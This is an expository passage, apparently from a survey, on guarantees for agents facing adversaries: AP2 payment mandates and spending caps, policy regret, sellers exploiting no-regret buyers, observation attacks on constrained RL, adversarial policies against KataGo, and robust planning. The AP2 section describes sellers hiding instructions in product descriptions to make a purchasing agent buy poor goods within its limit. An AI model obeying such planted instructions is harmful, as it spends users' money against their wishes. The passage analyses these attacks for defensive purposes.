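An agent can also lose value by bargaining for too long. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies supply contracts in which each side has private information and delay is costly. The agents reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of cases and secured 95.4 per cent of the possible joint gain. But they took about three rounds on average, and only 66.2 per cent of the gain was left after the cost of delay. Perfectly rational negotiators would have needed 1.25 rounds and kept 96.4 per cent.

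*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, counts every offer or deal worse than the agent's own limit as a critical violation. It records procedural errors separately and doesn't rely only on how often agents reach agreement.

### How payment standards record a limit

When an agent pays a shop, the companies that process the payment can enforce the user's spending limit if they know what it is. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, records the limit in a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may do. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to spend no more than $1,000 on two concert tickets and then leaves. Before leaving, the user signs an open mandate with these conditions. Once the agent has found tickets, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase, and the shop and the payment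 companies check it against the open one.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions a user can set, including a price range for each payment, a total budget, permitted sellers and dates, and how often the agent may pay. A limit on each payment doesn't replace a total budget, since an agent that may pay up to $100 a month for 12 months can spend $1,200. To check the budget, the software adds each new payment to those already approved under the same mandate. With a budget of $1,000, it approves two payments of $400 and refuses a third.

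AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the purchasing agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code, not a language model, to carry out every check. But one of its safeguards against spending the same money twice is a rule that the agent itself must follow: it may not present another open mandate until it learns that the previous one has failed. A compromised agent could ignore this rule, so *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists as a security requirement that the companies checking the payments reject reused mandates and enforce all cumulative limits. If two companies approve payments at the same time without sharing a running total, they can exceed the budget in the same way as the five simultaneous calls.

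The payments industry is still working on common rules. In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Mastercard contributed its own system for recording what a user has approved. In September, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began work on a shared way to recognise trusted purchasing agents, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up*.

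### Staying under a cap and spending well

A valid mandate proves that the agent had permission to pay, but not that the purchase was a good one. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2 controls which transactions go through, but not how the agent chooses them. A dishonest seller could hide instructions in a product description and persuade the agent to buy poor seats for $1,000. The price would be within the limit and the signatures would be valid, so every check would pass.

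Aviv and colleagues found 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight high-risk in at least one type of system. They demonstrated all eight on a test system of their own, because no complete public one was available. Without forging any signatures, their attacks change what the agent reads before it signs, so that it approves a purchase the user didn't want.

A spending cap limits how much a manipulated agent can waste, but the agent can still waste the full amount. Multiplier-based pacing compares each purchase's value with its price, but it can't help if the agent misjudges the value. The user can reduce the possible loss by naming permitted sellers, setting a short validity period and personally approving large purchases. AP2 supports all three measures and also lets a seller ask the user to return and confirm. Each measure leaves the agent less free to find a better offer. The budget for purchases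 the agent may still make alone should be no larger than the amount the user can afford to lose.

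## When the adversary can do more than the model allows

A spending cap enforced in software holds however the sellers behave. Most other guarantees depend on assumptions about the adversary, for example that it fixes its moves in advance or that its disturbances stay below a stated size. A real adversary may react to the agent, know the agent's learning rule, falsify the agent's observations or make moves that never came up in training. A theorem may then still hold but not bound what the user cares about, or it may no longer apply because one of its assumptions is false. Some systems have no theorem to begin with and rely only on a record of good results.

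### An adversary that reacts

Suppose an agent buys from the same supplier in 1,000 rounds and can pay promptly or late. Paying late saves it 1 unit. But the supplier remembers the last payment and sends better goods, worth 2 units more, after a prompt one. The agent's reward in each round is:

| | Paid promptly last time | Paid late last time |
|---|---|---|
| Pays promptly now | 3 | 1 |
| Pays late now | 4 | 2 |

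An agent that always pays late earns 2 units per round. Paying promptly in any one round would have earned it only 1, because the goods were already poor. Its ordinary regret is therefore zero, even though an agent that always pays promptly earns 3 units per round.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret compares the agent with an impossible alternative, in which the adversary reacts to the agent's actual moves while the agent secretly makes others. They define policy regret, which compares the agent with a fixed action to which the adversary would also have reacted. In terms of rewards, it is

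max over a of Σ rₜ(a, …, a) − E[Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)]

where the reward rₜ may depend on every action up to round t. The agent that always pays late has a policy regret of about 1,000 units. The agent that always pays promptly has none, but its ordinary regret is 1,000, since it could have gained 1 unit in each round by paying late. For any mixture of the two, the regrets add up to about 1,000. An algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret, such as Hedge, therefore ends up paying late almost every time.

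No algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against every adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary that reacts only to the agent's first move. If the agent starts with one particular action, every action loses 1 unit in every later round. Otherwise, no action loses anything. With two actions, the adversary can punish whichever first move is more likely, so the agent loses about 500 units or more on average over 1,000 rounds. Always taking the other action would have lost nothing. The agent's ordinary regret is zero, because all actions lose the same amount in each round after the first.

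Learning becomes possible again if the adversary has a limited memory. For an adversary that remembers the last m rounds, Arora and colleagues adapt an ordinary learning algorithm by making it repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds and then giving it only the average result. Earlier batches can affect at most the first m rounds of a new one. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret over T rounds is at most

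τ · R(T/τ) + T · m/τ + τ

In the supplier example with batches of 100 rounds, a batch of prompt payments after late ones earns 2.98 units per round, and a batch of late payments after prompt ones earns 2.02. The algorithm can now learn that paying promptly earns more.

With τ = 100, R(J) = √J and a million rounds, the bound is about 20,000 units if the adversary remembers one round and 210,000 if it remembers 20. For several standard actions and bandit feedback, policy regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm doesn't need the memory length m as an input, but the batches must be longer than m.

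Limits that the agent checks against every possible reply still hold against an adaptive adversary. These include a hard budget, the winning region of a safety game and the payoff floor of a maximin strategy. The error bound for adaptive conformal prediction also holds. But the repaired multiplier method for return targets has been proven only against an oblivious adversary.

### A seller that knows the learning rule

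An adversary can do more damage if it can predict how the agent learns. EXP3, a relative of Hedge for bandit feedback, computes the probability of choosing each action from its past results. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that repeats this computation and sets each action's loss equal to that probability. With two actions, the probabilities approach one half and the agent loses about half a unit per round, although playing either action every round would have led to a sublinear total loss.

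A seller can profit from such a rule without even reacting. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a buyer values an item at 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The buyer can decline or bid 1, which always wins. The seller gives the item away in the first half of the rounds and charges 1 for it in the second half.

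The buyer's learning rule is mean-based, which means it rarely takes an action whose total reward so far is much lower than another's. Hedge and common versions of EXP3 have this property. The buyer keeps a separate tally for each value and goes on bidding until the gains from the free items have gone. Over 1,200 rounds, the expected results are:

| Value | Buys until round | Gain in free half | Loss in second half | Total payment |
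|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 800 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| 1/2 | 1,200 | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The seller collects 400 units, compared with 300 from the best fixed price. By offering more bids and timing the free and expensive periods for each, a seller can collect almost all of the buyer's value, which is 600 units here. Braverman and colleagues prove this for every mean-based rule. The seller can fix the scheme in advance and doesn't need to know how the buyer's values are distributed.

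This doesn't contradict the buyer's regret guarantee. With a value of 1/2, the buyer ends with a gain of zero, which is as good as never buying or always bidding 1. The guarantee is true but too weak to protect the buyer's profit or a return target. In the example, the buyer pays 400 for 550 units of value, a return of about 1.4, and the return approaches 1 as the seller's scheme improves.

A buyer that never bids above its value is harder to exploit, but a seller can still beat the best fixed price. In another scheme from the same paper, bids of 1/2 always win, while bids of 1/4 win only after the first third of the rounds. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 because of its early gains, and the seller collects 350 units over 1,200 rounds.

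The buyer can close this gap by also comparing its results with what it would have earned by acting as if its value were lower. In the table, a buyer with a value of 1/2 would have done better to act as if its value were 1/4 and stop after round 800, losing 25 units in the second half instead of 75. Braverman and colleagues turn this comparison into a learning rule against which a seller can earn at most a sublinear amount more than the best fixed price would bring.

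For first-price auctions, *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) gives an algorithm that combines this protection with regret of order √T, even if the seller knows the exact algorithm and the distribution of values. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) describes such algorithms in general as far from fully understood.

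Low policy regret is not enough to protect a buyer from a seller that sets the terms in advance. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (2018) constructs an auction in which the buyer can make a small profit by always bidding just under its average value. If that average is 0.5, the buyer might bid 0.49 every round. A buyer with low policy regret must do about as well as this fixed bid, which may mean gaining only 0.01 per round while the seller collects nearly all the rest.

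### Protection for agents with budgets

In general games without budgets, an agent can protect itself by keeping its swap regret low. Its swap regret is low if it couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. An opponent then earns little more than its Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn per round by committing to a randomized strategy and letting the agent choose its best reply.

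Low regret on every interval repaired the multiplier method for return targets, but it doesn't prevent an opponent from earning more than its Stackelberg value. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a game with three actions per player in which a standard gradient method has regret of order √T on every interval. An opponent that changes its action at the right moments still earns about 1/2 per round, while its Stackelberg value is 1/3.

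A learner with a budget cannot guarantee low swap regret against every opponent, because it cannot guarantee even low ordinary regret. Researchers therefore require instead that the opponent earn little more than it could by openly committing to a strategy. An opponent that also has a budget may do best by spending heavily in one phase and sparingly in another, so the benchmark allows it a strategy with two phases.

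For second-price auctions, a simple form of pacing meets this standard. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) proves that a strategic rival can exceed the benchmark by at most on the order of T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is about 1 per cent of T, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that the pacing bidder's non-zero values are never tiny compared with the rival's. Without this condition, the rival can sometimes gain an amount almost proportional to T while the pacing bidder is still adjusting.

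In general games, the agent also has to randomise, because an opponent can exploit a deterministic policy by predicting it. Fikioris and colleagues' algorithm for these games forecasts the rewards and costs of its actions and plays the best reply the budget allows. If its earlier spending comes too close to the scheduled limit, it takes the zero-cost action, so it never exceeds its budget. No opponent can earn more than the benchmark plus an amount of order √T. If the opponent uses a fixed random strategy in each of a few intervals, the agent's regret on each interval is also of order √T.

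These theorems limit what the opponent gains, which may differ from what the agent loses. An adversary willing to lose money can still reduce the agent's reward. The guarantee therefore protects the agent better against a profit-seeking seller than against a saboteur.

A buyer can sometimes meet its constraints even against a strategic seller. *Learning to Price against a Budget and ROI Constrained Buyer* (2021) considers a buyer that always makes its best reply while the seller learns which price to charge. The buyer meets both its budget and its return target, and each side's regret grows only slightly faster than √T. This result assumes the buyer already knows how to reply to each price, which the agents in the earlier examples still had to learn.

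### Attacks on what the agent observes

An agent can violate a constraint even if the world behaves as the model predicts, because its observations may be wrong. In the earlier braking example, a vehicle travelling at 6 metres per second needs 9 metres to stop. If an attacker makes a distance of 8 metres look like 10, the shield lets the vehicle continue, and it may hit the wall. The shield's calculation is correct, but its safety proof holds only if the reading is correct too. If the agent knows that an attacker can change the reading by at most 2 metres, it can subtract 2 metres from every reading and remain safe.

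Other guarantees depend on different observations, or on none. A spending cap holds if the software keeps its own payment record and the attacker can't change it. A conformal controller adjusts its caution to the losses it observes, so an attacker who hides losses can make it take more and more risk. An agent that tosses a fair coin in matching pennies keeps its payoff floor without observing anything, but an agent that risks what it has gained from its opponent's mistakes must record the opponent's moves correctly.

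Policies trained by constrained reinforcement learning are vulnerable to small changes in their observations. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a standard multiplier method on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a car either circled a hazardous area or moved quickly between two safety boundaries. The attacker could change the observations within a fixed range, but not the true state.

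A maximum-cost attack chooses the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the highest expected cost. Xu and colleagues also designed an attack that aims to raise cost and lower reward using disturbances linked over time. The change in the disturbance from one step to the next must stay below a limit that grows with the size of earlier disturbances, so the attack can start gently and become stronger.

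Their defence, TCRL, estimates the worst future cost over all actions that false observations could cause, and trains the policy to keep this estimate within the limit. It also discourages regular patterns in the rewards that could help an attacker plan ahead. Xu and colleagues compared it with an older defence that trains against the maximum-cost attack. The table gives the average cost per episode, based on 50 episodes for each of ten random seeds:

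| Task | Standard policy, no attack | Standard policy, linked attack | Older defence, linked attack | TCRL, linked attack | Older defence, maximum-cost attack | TCRL, maximum-cost attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 7.78 | 75.44 | 25.32 | 3.84 | 8.58 | 15.56 |
| Ball, run | 4.55 | 241.54 | 29.32 | 1.56 | 4.58 | 6.62 |
| Car, circle | 0.18 | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.38 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
| Car, run | 0.00 | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

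TCRL had the lowest cost under the linked attack on all four tasks, although the improvement for the circling car was small. The older defence was better on all four against the maximum-cost attack.

In Xu and colleagues' own results, the linked attack is not the worst case, although they call it that. For TCRL, the simpler maximum-cost attack caused roughly three to four times as much cost. The linked attack also left TCRL with 6 to 18 per cent more reward than it earned without any attack, so it would not suit an attacker trying to reduce reward.

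The paper proves that an exact calculation would find the highest cost a bounded attack can cause. As with the learned safety values described earlier, the proof doesn't cover the neural network estimate that the trained policy relies on.

### Moves absent from training

An attacker may also succeed with legal moves that the agent has rarely or never encountered. KataGo, a strong open-source program for the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker specifically to beat it. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

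The attacker played so poorly that amateurs could beat it. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* illustrates its main trick. The attacker builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but still gives itself a high chance of winning even after its position is lost. Human experts learned to use the attack without a computer, and it also worked against other strong Go programs.

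KataGo never had a proven limit on its exploitability, so no theorem failed here. Its record against ordinary opponents showed that it played well on average. The certified poker strategies described earlier do have a proven limit, but proving one requires searching the whole game, which is impossible in full-size Go.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developers, who had already added hand-made examples of the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each program. The table includes the original attack for comparison. A visit is one step of the program's search, and KataGo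 reaches superhuman strength at about 64 visits per move.

| Program | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search often helped. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the same attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The defences also stopped most attacks they had trained against, but attackers found new versions of the ring trick that looked almost the same to a human. One attacker used less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent on training the program from the nine-round defence. It beat that program in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but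 in only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits.

Another attacker used a different method to win 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules then prevented it from recapturing. Defences for other AI systems have failed in a similar way. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, describes a cycle in which researchers defend against known attacks and attackers then find ways round the defence.

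Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, which would require more efficient ways to find them. In their nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. They also suggest training methods that search for an equilibrium across many strategies, and programs that keep adapting while someone is trying to exploit them.

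There is no published evidence of a complete defence for KataGo. Its training site announced stronger networks in March and April 2026 but did not mention a fix for the ring attack. In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This account comes from a user-uploaded article, 凤凰网科技's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which gives no game records or win rates.

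Ordinary strong play can also beat KataGo, but so far only with a handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match 2–1 in July with a two-stone head start. Shin won the last game by focusing on territory and avoiding aggressive fights, but he doubted that the result could be repeated consistently. The match tested how well KataGo plays against an excellent opponent, while the trained attackers searched for the positions in which it plays worst.

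## When the world is less hostile than assumed

An agent that prepares for the worst possible opponent may earn far less than it could against an ordinary one. In a zero-sum game, the maximin strategy gives up only what the agent could have won from the opponent's mistakes. In a general-sum game, where both sides can gain or lose together, it can also miss outcomes that would benefit both.

The stag hunt is a standard example. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and cooperation pays only if both choose it. In the version that Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, use, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's first:

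| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 0.75 |
| Agent defects | 0.75, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

An agent that cooperates with probability p earns (1 − p)/4 against a partner who defects, so its guaranteed payoff is highest, at 0.25, when it never cooperates. If both players reason this way, each collects 25 units over 100 rounds instead of the 100 they would get by always cooperating. Never cooperating protects the agent from a partner who defects while it cooperates, but that partner would earn 0.75 instead of 1, giving up 0.25 to make the agent lose 1.

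### An opponent who is probably rational

In Ganzfried's safe equilibrium, the opponent has probability h of doing whatever hurts the agent most, and otherwise plays a best response to the agent's strategy. The agent plays a best response to this mixture. Setting h to 0 gives an ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, and setting it to 1 gives the maximin strategy.

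In the stag hunt, if the rational partner cooperates, the agent's expected payoffs are

1 − h for cooperating

0.75 · (1 − h) + 0.25 · h = 0.75 − 0.5h for defecting

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when h is at most one half. At h = 0.2, cooperating earns 0.8 and defecting earns 0.65. But if the partner is hostile, an agent that cooperates gets 0 instead of the 0.25 it could have secured by defecting. The agent also has to assume that a rational partner expects it to cooperate, because mutual defection is also a safe equilibrium at every value of h.

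Ganzfried's example is the game of chicken. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if neither does they get −10 each. The maximin strategy is always to swerve. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves 90 per cent of the time. This remains the agent's safe equilibrium strategy up to h = 0.1, above which the agent should always swerve. The switch comes at 0.1 because going straight beats swerving only if the other driver goes straight less than 10 per cent of the time, and a hostile driver always goes straight. Always swerving improves the agent's worst case from −1.9 to −1, but a rational opponent then goes straight and the agent loses 1, compared with an average loss of 0.1 in the mixed equilibrium.

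A player can also sometimes guard against the worst case without giving up any of the equilibrium payoff. In another of Ganzfried's games, a defender protects one of three targets. The defender's Nash strategy yields about −0.96 in equilibrium but −3.06 in the worst case, while the maximin strategy guarantees the same −0.96. For h between 0.314 and 0.569, the safe equilibrium uses a third strategy, with a worst case of −1.77.

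To use the method, the agent has to know the opponent's payoffs and choose h. Neither is easy, since an opponent who looks irrational may value the outcomes differently. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, but finding one is in general at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody has a fast general method for that.

### Investing in cooperation

If the game repeats, the agent can find out whether its partner is friendly while risking only a small stake. Roman and colleagues' algorithm, ARCTIC, keeps a balance of risk capital, much like the balance of gifts that lets an agent exploit an opponent safely. In each round it does the following:

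1. It assumes that the partner rewards cooperation with a probability equal to the capital, and is hostile otherwise.
2. It plays a best response to this belief.
3. It adds to the capital its strategy's expected payoff against the partner's actual move, minus the maximin value. The capital can't exceed 1.

Cooperation differs from exploiting mistakes because a friendly partner returns more than the agent risked, and the agent can risk the surplus again. In a simplified model by Roman and colleagues, the partner's reward for cooperation arrives with a delay. If this reward is as large as the loss from being exploited, the agent can set its probability of cooperating to the sum of its probabilities in the previous two rounds. Starting from 1 per cent, the probability rises as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and the agent cooperates with certainty from the twelfth round. The agent's expected loss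 is at most its initial stake, however long the game lasts.

Roman and colleagues also trained neural-network agents on 100 rounds of the stag hunt. The maximin total is 25.

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agent | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 73.4 | 24.6 |

Two ARCTIC agents without capital hardly ever cooperate, since neither can risk cooperating first. Giving the agent some initial capital lowered its payoff by about 0.25 units against the defector and raised it by 46 with a copy of itself. The gain depends on the partner cooperating in return, but the limit on losses holds whatever the partner does. ARCTIC doesn't protect the agent from a partner who takes nearly all the profit but leaves the agent slightly more than its maximin value.

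### Worst cases that can't happen together

Planning in changing states raises a different problem, because an agent can combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose a trader sells umbrellas in the morning, earning 10 units if it rains, and sunscreen in the afternoon, earning 10 if it doesn't. The chance of rain, p, is unknown but the same all day, so the expected income is 10p + 10(1 − p) = 10, whatever p is. A planner that finds the worst p separately for each half of the day assumes a dry morning and a wet afternoon, and predicts an income of 0. A trader who relied on that prediction would take any other job that paid at least 1 unit.

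Planners make this assumption because it keeps the calculation manageable. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some uncertainty set, and it wants the highest reward in the worst case. The set is rectangular if the adversary can choose the probabilities in each state independently of its choices elsewhere. The worst case in a state then depends only on the values of the states that may follow, so the planner can solve

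v(s) = max over π of min over P of E[r + γ · v(s′)]

one state at a time and repeat until the values settle. Here π is the agent's mixed action in state s, P the transition probabilities allowed there, r the reward, s′ the next state, and γ a factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case reward of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Grand-Clément (2026) proves this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. The paper also shows that, among closed, bounded and convex uncertainty sets, only rectangular ones ensure that, whatever the rewards, a single policy is optimal for every distribution over the starting states.

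An example by Grand-Clément has the same structure as the trader's day. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the same unknown parameter p applies in both. The adversary would like p to be 1 in one state and 0 in the other, but it must choose one value for both, so the agent can guarantee an expected reward of 0.25. If the adversary could choose p separately in each state, the agent could guarantee only 0.

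Learning is also useless against an adversary that can choose again at every visit. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the agent chooses a door every second step. If the doors never change, the agent can pick at random the first time, learn which door has the reward, and take that door from then on. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted reward is about 4.29. If the adversary can swap the doors before each visit, the agent can do no better than pick at random every time, which lowers the expected discounted reward to about 2.37.

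A planner can avoid some of this pessimism by describing more precisely how the model could be wrong. One way is to use a non-rectangular set of possible errors, which doesn't treat each state separately. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) points out that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can calculate the worst case to high precision for all such sets. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that this hardness result doesn't apply to sets that limit the error by its L_p norm, a standard measure of distance, and gives an efficient way to evaluate a policy for them. Non-rectangular sets make the agent less pessimistic by ruling out some combinations of errors, but the agent loses its guarantee if one of those combinations occurs.

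### Guarantees that weaken with drift

The 2009 impossibility result rules out sublinear regret and violation together when constraints can change arbitrarily, but real constraints may change only a little. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* measures the change by

C = min over g of Σₜ Σₐ |gₜ(a) − g(a)|

where gₜ(a) is the expected amount by which action a exceeds the limit in round t, and g is the fixed reference that fits best. With several constraints, C is the largest of their values. Rewards don't enter into it and may change in any way.

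For example, suppose one supplier is normally 0.2 units under the limit, but is 0.3 over it in 100 of a million rounds. All the other suppliers stay the same. The difference is 0.5 units in each of those 100 rounds, so C is 50. If the supplier were instead 1 unit over the limit in half the rounds and 1 under it in the rest, C would be a million.

If the agent sees after each round what every action would have done, regret and violation are both of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors. Regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the limits over the whole run, the same demanding benchmark as in the impossibility result. In the violation total, rounds under the limit don't offset rounds over it. The agent doesn't need to know C. However, some fixed policy must meet the limits by a positive margin m in every round, and the part of the regret that comes from C is divided by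 m.

The method works because drift has less and less effect on averages. After t rounds, it can have shifted the agent's estimate of a constraint by at most C/t. In early rounds this may wrongly exclude the best policy, but a mixture of the best policy and a safe one remains available, in which the best policy has a share of

m / (m + 2C/t)

With m = 0.5 and C = 50, that share is a third after 100 rounds and 98 per cent after 10,000.

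The same bounds hold if the agent sees only the reward of its chosen action but still sees the constraints for every action. They get worse if it sees the constraints only for the chosen action. If the agent has tried an action only ten times, the action may have drifted in exactly those rounds, which would badly distort the average. The agent therefore starts by trying every action T^β times, for a β it chooses. Its regret is then of order √T + T^β + C · T^(1−β), and its violation is of order √T + T^β + C. This version also requires a single action that is always strictly within the limits.

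The table shows regret and then violation for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the division by m:

| Drift C | All constraints visible | Chosen action only, β = 1/2 | Chosen action only, β = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000; 1,000 | 1,000; 1,000 | 32,000; 32,000 |
| 50 | 1,050; 1,050 | 51,000; 1,050 | 33,000; 32,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000; 2,000 | over a million; 2,000 | 63,000; 33,000 |

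With a drift of 1,000, the regret bound for β = 1/2 is useless, because regret can't exceed a million anyway. A longer trial phase helps, but it adds a lot of regret if the constraints hardly change, and the agent has to choose β without knowing C. The paper conjectures that some extra regret is unavoidable when the agent sees only its chosen action, but doesn't prove this.

### Arbitrary values in random order

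Another way to weaken the adversary is to let it choose every reward and cost but not their order. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in the Random Order Model*, study an agent with a budget that faces such a shuffled sequence. It sees what every action would have earned and cost after each round. With high probability, its regret is of order

1/b² + √T/b

up to logarithmic factors, against the best fixed policy that stays within the per-round budget b on average. The agent also keeps to its budget. With b = 0.5 and a million rounds, this comes to about 2,000 units before constants and logarithms. In the earlier two-halves example, no agent could guarantee a ratio below 5/4, but once the early and late items are shuffled together, the agent sees both kinds from the start and can plan for the mixture.

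An algorithm designed for independent random draws may not work on shuffled data. Bernasconi and colleagues show this with an artificial algorithm that plays its first action until a loss repeats, then switches to a sensible rule. If the losses are drawn independently from 10,000 equally likely values, the first repeat comes after about 125 rounds on average, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. But if each of the 10,000 values occurs exactly once in a shuffled sequence, no loss repeats and the algorithm never switches.

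Their solution divides the run into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of a block, the agent draws at random from its past observations and trains an ordinary algorithm on the draws, with a slightly reduced budget. It then plays each action as often as the trained algorithm did. This works because the past and the next block are both random samples of the same sequence, so their averages are similar. A company that controls the order of its agent's cases can obtain the guarantee by shuffling them, but the guarantee is lost if a seller decides when to make each offer.

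### A worst-case limit with a good average

An agent that has a probabilistic model but doesn't fully trust it can use the model to raise its average result while still planning for the worst case to stay within its limit. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, call this beyond-worst-case synthesis. The task is to find a strategy that meets a threshold whatever the environment does and has a high expected value under a given model of the environment.

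Consider a courier who must deliver a parcel within 60 minutes. Walking always takes 45 minutes. A bus takes 10, and according to the timetable data it arrives at the end of each five-minute interval with probability one half. The courier has three natural strategies:

| Strategy | Average time if the model is right | Longest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at once | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
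| Wait for the bus however long it takes | 20 minutes | unlimited |
| Wait up to 15 minutes, then walk | 23.1 minutes | 60 minutes |

The third strategy gets most of the benefit of the bus and never misses the deadline. If the model is wrong, for example because the buses are on strike, the courier only loses time. The strategy needs a deadline later than the earliest one the courier could guarantee to meet. A 45-minute deadline would leave no time to wait, and a 50-minute deadline would raise the average to 32.5 minutes. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2014), in *Expectations or Guarantees?*, likewise describe the threshold as strict but relaxed.

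The extra computation depends on the objective. *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) reports that for long-run average payoffs, the combined problem is in the same complexity class as finding the worst-case guarantee alone. For problems like the courier's, where the agent wants to reach a target at the lowest total cost, the paper reports that the worst-case guarantee alone takes polynomial time, while the algorithm for the combined problem has a running time that also grows with the magnitude of the numbers in the input. A softer version for average payoffs requires the threshold to hold only with probability one under the model. This version takes polynomial time, but its guarantee depends on the model being right about what can happen.

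### Pessimism only about what a hypothesis leaves open

The courier's model gives a probability for everything. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows a model to leave some things open. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is one probability distribution over what may happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set of distributions. In its simplest form, the rule gives each hypothesis H a weight w(H) and chooses the policy that solves

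max over π of Σ w(H) · min over P in H of E[reward of π under P]

The agent averages over its hypotheses but takes the worst case within each one.

Suppose every offer costs 1 unit and is worth between 0 and 2. Under the first hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.8, morning offers are worth 2 and afternoon offers could have any value in that range. Under the second, which has a weight of 0.2, all offers could have any value in that range. Each hypothesis is scored by its worst case. Buying a morning offer scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so the agent buys. Buying in the afternoon scores −1 under both hypotheses, so it declines. An agent that applied the maximin rule to every possible pattern of values would never buy. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have to assign probabilities to the values of afternoon offers without any basis.

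If an agent updates every distribution in a set when it learns and then plans for the new worst case, it may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt, because the worst distribution can differ from one history to another. Rectangular sets avoid this by allowing a different worst case after every history. Infra-Bayesian updating instead keeps track of how much reward each distribution would have produced in the histories that didn't occur, so the agent can follow its original plan without assuming that incompatible worst cases happen together.

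The agent gains only if what its hypotheses specify is correct. If morning offers are worthless, it loses 1 unit on each one it buys until it learns this. It also misses afternoon offers if they are good. The calculation can also be intractable, because a hypothesis may be a non-rectangular set of transition probabilities, and finding the worst case over such a set is NP-hard even for a fixed policy.
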